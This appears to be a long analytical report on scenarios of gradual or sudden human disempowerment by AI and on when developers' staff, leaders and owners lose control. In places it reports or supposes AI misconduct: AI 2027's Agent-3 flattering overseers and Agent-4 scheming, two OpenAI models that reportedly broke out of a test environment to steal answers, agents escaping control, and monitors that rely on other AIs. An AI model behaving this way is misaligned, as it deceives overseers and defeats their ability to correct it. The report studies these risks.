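A made-up example shows how quickly a share can shrink. Suppose a group owns 10% of the world's wealth, and its wealth grows by 10% a year while everyone else's grows by 40%. After ten years the group is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times richer. The rest is 1.4¹⁰, or about 28.9, times richer. The group's share is now

(0.1 × 2.6) / (0.1 × 2.6 + 0.9 × 28.9) ≈ 1%.

The result depends heavily on the gap between the two growth rates:

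| The group's annual growth | How many times richer after ten years | Share of world wealth after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.6 | 1.0% |
| 25% | 9.3 | 3.5% |
| 35% | 20.1 | 7.2% |
| 40%, the same as everyone else | 28.9 | 10% |

In the first row, the group experiences relative disempowerment. Its members can buy far more of anything that has become cheaper, but they could easily lose an auction for land.

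Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises an argument for the last row. If everyone has equally good AI investment advisers, everyone earns the same return. Each person's share of wealth then stays what it was before AI took over the work, so an owner who starts with a large share would keep it forever.

People with equal advice may still not have equal opportunities, because the law kept most people from investing in private AI developers. In the discussion of Davidson's notes, one commenter argued that such rules restrict AI systems at least as much as people, so they don't explain how AI would overtake human owners. Davidson concluded that the rules favour the humans who are allowed to invest, including the existing owners of AI developers. Those owners would probably be in the group whose wealth grows at 40%, unless AI systems were growing their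 own wealth even faster.

If the state stopped enforcing property rights, owners in an automated economy would have no wages to fall back on.

### Losing control to other people

Davidson and Kulveit argue mostly about whether leaders would lose control to AI. In an August 2026 critique, Jedlička says gradual scenarios should spell out how people would respond along the way. An AI developer's leaders could lose control through several of the responses he describes, even while the AI still obeyed them.

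Jedlička imagines an organised conflict in which AI companies' workers, suppliers and infrastructure providers join with AI entrepreneurs to defend the industry that pays them. People who have lost their jobs or their independence could form an opposing movement. If the conflict turned into a revolution, he expects AI companies and researchers could be among its targets.

Such movements have a mixed historical record. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811–12, and farm labourers broke threshing machines in the Swing Riots of 1830–34, but the direct effects often didn't last. Jedlička thinks displaced workers may be better placed to organise this time because many of them are highly skilled. Hollywood's writers have already gone on strike partly over AI. Jedlička also warns that a failed revolt can strengthen whoever is in power and delay change for decades.

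Where a company is based also matters. Jedlička expects the European Union's labour protections to reduce the shock of job losses, and the Chinese Communist Party to control more tightly how companies deploy AI. The United States has given its developers much more freedom, and they can use their power to influence legislators. An American chief executive might therefore start with more control but face a more sudden backlash.

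People who grow up with AI companions or carers may become attached to them and campaign on their behalf, while others may come to resent AI telling them what to do. If a chief executive tried to withdraw a popular AI, people attached to it could protest.

Jedlička calls upheaval set off by the mere expectation of very powerful AI a "social singularity", and he thinks it could even prevent the technology from arriving. He admits he hasn't worked out when each of these responses would be decisive, so his paper gives scenario writers a list of things to include but little basis for predicting who would win. He also accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before a revolt suddenly interrupted them.

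### An off switch that nobody uses

Davidson's leaders could always switch their AI off. GideonF (2025), in *The many paths to permanent disempowerment even with shutdownable AIs*, asks whether people could lose control for good even if researchers knew how to build powerful AI that shuts down when asked and doesn't try to prevent it. Duvenaud, Douglas, Krueger and Kulveit supervised the project, so it extends their paper more than it tests it. GideonF describes eight ways this could happen:

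- Only a few people keep any power, such as a board that can still switch off its automated chief executive.
- The people with the switch give it up voluntarily.
- Someone later builds a misaligned AI that seeks power, perhaps because the old alignment method doesn't work on stronger systems.
- The law gives AI systems a right not to be shut down.
- AI systems come to dominate culture, which gradually turns against human control.
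- Society depends on AI so completely that shutting it down would be catastrophic.
- Organisations that ever use the switch lose to those that never do.
- People can't coordinate well enough for everyone to use it together.

In the power concentration scenario, an AI developer's leaders might be the ones who gain control. In the other scenarios, they could lose it along with everyone else, even with an honest AI adviser.

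The people who run AI companies might give up the off switch for ordinary reasons that make removing it look like good management. A founder could trust an AI more than any human successor, or think it wrong to be able to switch off something that might have feelings. A board member might worry that other members or hackers will shut the AI down at a bad moment.

GideonF and Davidson also make different assumptions about cooperation. Davidson expects leaders to choose repeatedly whether to cooperate. GideonF suggests that the choice may be closer to a prisoner's dilemma played only once, in which each company wants its rivals to switch off their AI first so that it can overtake them before switching off its own. Which of them is right depends on how quickly a company can recover from a pause. A developer that can catch up after a month's pause can risk cooperating to see what the others do,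 but if the pause means losing for good, it will have no later chance to punish a rival that kept going.

One commenter doubted that this is a new problem. The law protects companies, so even a large majority of citizens can't reliably get a particular company to turn off a particular data centre today. Krueger replied that software that helps turn money into influence, such as trading and marketing algorithms, had arguably been weakening people's control already. The change would be greater for the company's chief executive, who can still have the data centre turned off at short notice, though she may have to explain the decision to the board.

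## Which assumptions decide when developers lose

Davidson and Kulveit focus mainly on AI that does what its users want. The scenarios also differ in how fast AI improves, who uses it first and what governments do, and each of these can make developers lose earlier or later than other groups. Several of the writers hardly mention staff, so entries marked "probably" are inferences.

| Scenario | Developers' staff | Developers' leaders and owners | Other workers | Citizens | States |
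|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano's 2019 essay | Probably lose useful work once AI is too complex to check | Lose control early, while getting richer | Richer for a while | Lose control at about the same stage as investors | Lose control of their own institutions, or slow down and fall behind |
| Critch's production web | Probably lose work once the software can upgrade itself | Probably lose control with their customers' boards | Lose work within a few years, on generous terms | Comfortable until food and water run out | Regulators lose track at about the same time as boards |
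| Christiano's 2021 story | Probably lose work early, as AI designs AI | Keep jobs and profits, but lose control as machines take over the checking | Factories and warehouses automate first | Lose control along with leaders | Could stop early on, at the price of military weakness |
| AI 2027, race ending | Most lose useful work in June 2027 | Lose control around December 2027, while getting richer | Many lose jobs in 2028 | Lose their last chance around December 2027 | Same as citizens |
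| AI 2027, slowdown ending | Most lose useful work in June 2027, alignment experts in April 2028 | OpenBrain's leaders share control, and rivals' owners lose their computers | Lose jobs from early 2028 | Keep elections, but don't control the AI | US officials share control, and China's leaders lose it by mid-2028 |
| *Gradual Disempowerment* | Probably lose income along with other workers | Gain first and lose control late | Lose income first | Lose leverage next | Politicians keep office and pass on AI advice |
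| *The Intelligence Curse* | Among the first to lose work | Executives lose work last, if ever, and owners keep their shares | Lose work from the most junior upwards | Lose leverage after workers do | Depend on taxes from AI |
| 80,000 Hours' Apex AI | Not described | Executives gain control by 2035 | Not described | Lose influence by 2032 | Lose control to Apex by 2035 |

Staff lose useful work early in most of the scenarios that discuss them. What happens to leaders and owners varies much more. Each thought experiment below changes one assumption and keeps the rest of the story the same. In reality, the assumptions would often change together. For example, a faster takeoff also makes it more likely that AI does most of its early work inside the lab.

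### Takeoff speed

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, companies need years to turn their profits from automation into friendlier laws, because customers have to sign contracts and legislators have to pass bills. If AI instead went from human level to far beyond it in six months, a developer would have little time to collect revenue, and its owners would miss most of their years of growing wealth. Wages wouldn't fall first, because most employers would still be deciding what to buy. The developer's leaders would be the first people to rely on systems they couldn't understand, so developers would be the first to lose control instead of nearly the last.

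Evidence on the speed of AI progress comes largely from METR, which measures an AI's time horizon, meaning how long a task can take a skilled human before the AI's success rate falls to 50%. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026) found that time horizons on its mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that the best public models had reached 27 hours. If that pace continues, the best public models will be able to do month-long tasks of this kind at the same success rate in nine or ten months, and year-long ones in a little under two years.

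That would not mean they could do every job. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, whereas most jobs involve other people and messier goals. The human times also come from people with little background knowledge of the task, like new hires, so an experienced employee might finish much sooner.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that such forecasts greatly overestimate what AI can do in real research. Between June and October, the length of real tasks that OpenAI's models could complete with 80% reliability grew far more slowly than AI 2027 or METR's trend would predict. Naam uses little data from Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable detail.

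The best evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. METR estimated that by October 2026 the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to AI, with a lot of uncertainty. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

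By a rough calculation, this would fall around January 2027 in AI 2027. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute about half of normal AI progress to better algorithms and half to more computing power. That month, their Agent-2 triples the pace of algorithmic progress while computing power grows as usual, so overall progress is (3 + 1) / 2, or twice as fast. Anthropic seems to have been at about that point in October 2026. In the scenario's January 2027, OpenBrain's researchers are managing teams of AIs, and most of the researchers have five months of useful work left.

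METR's estimate could be too high because it relies on tasks that are easy to check and because progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* warns that an extreme intelligence explosion may be hard to detect in advance or to rule out. The 2026 evidence makes a takeoff lasting decades look unlikely but can't settle whether developers would have months or years.

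### Inside the lab or across the economy

OpenBrain keeps its best models to itself for months. If it had sold each model as soon as it was ready, and its customers had automated their offices before OpenBrain automated its research, accountants and programmers elsewhere would have lost their jobs first. OpenBrain's researchers might have been among the last people doing useful work at a computer.

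Its leaders would also have faced furious voters much earlier, while their staff could still follow what the AI was doing. In the race ending, unemployment has risen by only one percentage point when the Oversight Committee votes 6–4 to continue. After a year of mass layoffs, two of those six members might well have voted the other way. Politicians would then have taken money and freedom from the leaders and owners before an AI could take control from them.

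So far, AI has taken over work at the lab much faster than elsewhere. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means Claude could complete most of a task from a brief instruction while a person supervised. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the estimate on internal records, including Slack messages, and found no area in which Claude worked entirely without people.

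The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic's human researchers still control the development process and mostly use AI as an assistant. Those using the best internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated this as very weak evidence, since the answers came from informal polls and one person's gain doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount. The figures suggest that the researchers are doing a shrinking share of the work, but they don't show that anyone at Anthropic has lost a job.

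Outside the labs, Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that US employers attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month in an economy with roughly 160 million jobs, and unemployment in November was 4%. But IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026) notes that the count leaves out hiring freezes and people who leave without being replaced. Most office jobs in Laine's scenario disappear in these ways, so a count of layoffs would miss nearly all of the losses. On the other hand, some employers may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway.

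Signs of trouble are clearer among younger workers. Goldman found that the unemployment gap between entry-level and experienced workers was 0.6 percentage points wider than its pre-pandemic average, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Warns AI Is Cutting Jobs Beyond Silicon Valley* (2026). In an OECD survey, nearly half of the employers that had cut staff because of AI said younger workers were hit harder, while 9% said this of older or more experienced workers. People Matters' *Goldman Sachs links 208,000 job cuts to AI since 2023* (2026) also reports that employers using AI were more than three times as likely to have added staff as to have cut them. These comparisons can't separate the effect of AI from other reasons companies hire fewer graduates.

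Goldman expects AI to displace about 9% of US workers over ten years, and many of them would find other work, according to IBTimes UK's *'AI Labor Disruption'* (2026). The share of Anthropic's research that Claude leads rose by about 25 points in six months. The two figures measure different things, but the difference in pace between AI research and the wider job market is more like AI 2027 than *Gradual Disempowerment*. The main exception is that a junior designer may already have lost a job to AI, while Anthropic's researchers still have theirs.

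### Obedient, mildly misaligned or power-seeking

In Drago and Laine's scenario, the AI's owners do well because it keeps working for them. AI 2027, by Kokotajlo and colleagues, describes two models that depart from this assumption to different degrees. Agent-3 is misaligned but not hostile. It is honest only about things that could be checked during training and otherwise tries to look good to its overseers, while Agent-4 schemes against them.

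If the developers in *The Intelligence Curse* had Agent-3, their owners would still get dividends, because it's easy to check whether money has arrived. But a chief executive who asked something harder to check, such as whether the government was about to seize the company, might get whichever answer she seemed to want. She would gradually lose control while the shareholders got richer, much like the investors in Christiano's 2019 essay.

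With Agent-4, the owners would keep their wealth only as long as the AI needed them. In Drago and Laine's scenario, companies have also replaced nearly all their employees by then, so a board that discovered the problem would have almost nobody left to run the company without the AI. Employees lose their jobs in all three versions, even if the AI is perfectly obedient.

Real models don't fit neatly into these categories. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the two OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face had broken out of a test environment to steal the answers to a test they were taking. This looks more like cheating for a high score than a bid for lasting power, though a system seeking power could use the same skills.

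In August, Anthropic's monitors checked more than a billion decisions by its AI agents and blocked over 20,000, or about one in 47,000. Some of the blocked decisions may have been ordinary mistakes. A separate system reviews what agents have already done, and only about 50 of its most serious cases a week reach a human, according to Mint. If Anthropic's AI were scheming, the company's staff would therefore depend heavily on other AIs to notice.

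Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, said in September that the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to have one. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* also says Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, worries about agents that escape human control, earn money and buy their own computing power. Developers' shareholders would get no dividends from those agents and might have to compete with them.

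### How many developers compete

In Critch's scenario, company boards stop meeting with their automated chief executives because they fear falling behind competitors. If only one company sold the management software, it could require every customer's board to meet with its AI once a month, and no board would fall behind by complying. Boards would keep control for longer, and the software company's leaders would have extraordinary power over the whole economy.

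If there were only one AI developer, its owners could charge customers most of what those customers saved by automating, since nobody else would be selling the software for less. With 20 similar developers, customers would keep most of that money, and the developers' leaders would have little more control than anyone else. A single developer would be more vulnerable to the state, though, because a government that wanted control of AI would only have to take over one company.

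Several developers lead the industry in late 2026, and their revenue is growing very fast. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, found that frontier companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025. In early 2026 it was growing at an eightfold annual rate. Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year and OpenAI's three- to fourfold. Another year at those rates would roughly triple Anthropic's revenue relative to OpenAI's, so the industry could become more concentrated quite quickly.

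Owners are clearly still in the stage where they gain, but much of their wealth depends on what investors expect to happen next. OpenAI's $500 billion valuation in 2025 was about 25 times its annualised revenue. Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public, which should make it easier for its early investors and employees to sell their holdings. An engineer who sells her shares and then loses her job could live comfortably for decades in the slower scenarios, but only until mid-2030 in AI 2027's race ending.

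### When the state takes over, protects or yields

In February 2027, shortly before China steals one of OpenBrain's models, a White House staffer gives the President a list of options that includes nationalising the company. His advisers, who are technology executives, say nationalisation would "kill the goose that lays the golden eggs", and he decides against it.

If the President had nationalized OpenBrain, its owners would have been the first to lose. They would have lost the company four months before most of its researchers stopped being useful, though they might have received compensation. The chief executive might also have lost her job. But Agent-4 would presumably still have arrived on schedule, and officials would presumably have trusted it as the executives did. If the officials had made the same decisions, the AI would still have taken control, though from a slightly different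 group of people, and everyone would still have died in 2030.

If the government yielded completely, there would be no Oversight Committee, and OpenBrain's leaders would decide on their own whether to keep using Agent-4. They would have more power for a couple of months, but would probably be less likely to stop using it. In the race ending as written, the government mostly protects OpenBrain, even when the company's rivals ask for regulation.

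The US government did all three to some degree in 2026. Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Nolan describes these interventions as having few rules and little transparency. Government officials, rather than AI systems, have therefore already taken from developers' leaders some control over when they can sell a product.

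The government has been much less willing to limit what the companies build. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "we can't pause" because China wouldn't. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for regulation and a slowdown, President Trump dismissed fears about AI as a hoax and rejected new rules. Companies also have influence. New York legislator Alex Bores wrote in a post quoted by Axios that technology companies often say one thing in public and pay lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits.

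If the administration, which can halt sales, came to see AI developers as a threat, the developers' owners might lose a great deal well before AI harmed them. At present, the administration seems more worried about losing to China.

### Machines that still need people

The companies in Critch's production web can eventually operate without human help, so they are unaffected when people run out of food and water. If their robots never became very good at repairs, the companies would need human electricians to fix transformers and replace cooling pumps, and they would have to spend money on farmland and drinking water to keep those electricians alive.

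If companies still needed people to do repairs, people would be much less likely to die, and electricians could strike. Developers' owners would probably live longer too, but they would have to share more of their profits with repair workers. Their software engineers would be no better off, because the software can already upgrade itself. Boards could still lose control, because a company can depend on its electricians without letting them or the board decide what it does.

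Machines need a lot of human labour today. Goldman Sachs estimates that US construction linked to data centres employs 319,000 more people than the industry's normal trend. Its *How will AI affect the US labor market* projects that the country will need about 500,000 more workers by 2030 just to meet growing demand for power.

Much of this work is temporary. Fortune (2026) cites an estimate by the American Edge Project that the data centre boom will create about 4.7 million temporary construction jobs but only around 697,000 permanent ones in operations. Workers' power depends on how hard they are to replace as well as how many there are, so a small crew that can shut down a data centre by stopping work may have more power than a million builders who have finished theirs. Good repair robots would reduce workers' power much more than the end of the construction boom would.

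### Would leaders be careful if they expected to die too?

A common argument for trusting developers is that their leaders would also suffer in any catastrophe. How much this should influence a selfish leader depends on when the catastrophe would happen.

Suppose a chief executive values everything she would lose in a catastrophe at 100 points. Racing ahead is worth 5 points to her now, but it raises the chance of catastrophe by 10 percentage points. She discounts the future by 10% a year, so the expected cost of a catastrophe *t* years away is

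0.10 × 100 / 1.1ᵗ.

If the catastrophe would come in three years, she puts the loss at about 7.5 points and slows down. If it would come in 20 years, she puts the loss at about 1.5 points and races. She switches from slowing down to racing when the catastrophe is a little over seven years away. A more patient person, who discounted by only 3% a year, would put the loss at 5.5 points even at 20 years and would still slow down.

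All this assumes that her decision substantially changes the risk. If rivals would build the same AI anyway, racing might add only one percentage point to it. Her expected loss from racing would then be about 0.75 points even with three years to live, so she would race in both cases, because caution would do little to prevent her early death.

The usual reply is that a leader who sees the end coming has good reason to act long before it arrives. In AI 2027's race ending, the last plausible chance to prevent the deaths comes two and a half years before them. She may also dislike losing control in itself. Suppose she expects to lose control in three years and die in 20, and assigns 60 of the 100 points to control and 40 to the rest. The expected cost is now

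0.10 × (60 / 1.1³ + 40 / 1.1²⁰) ≈ 5.1 points,

which is just enough to make her slow down. But this works only if she knows she is losing control, and in several of the scenarios the leaders have no idea.

Some leaders of real AI developers see the danger and have started to act. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading developers, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a statement asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development. The statement didn't ask any company to slow down immediately. In September, Amodei called for a voluntary global slowdown, which OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported, according to The Indian Express. OpenAI also paused some of its training after the Hugging Face hack.

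A company that expects to win the race would give up a lot by supporting these things, so its support is some evidence of caution. They also fit the version of the example in which one company slowing down by itself achieves very little, because most of the leaders are asking for a slowdown that would bind their rivals too. How Anthropic divides its computing power is a more direct measure of its caution. In a sample week in July, about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research and development went to safety work.

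Amodei published his call for a slowdown on 12 September, a month into METR's review of Anthropic, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) and Infobae. METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before.
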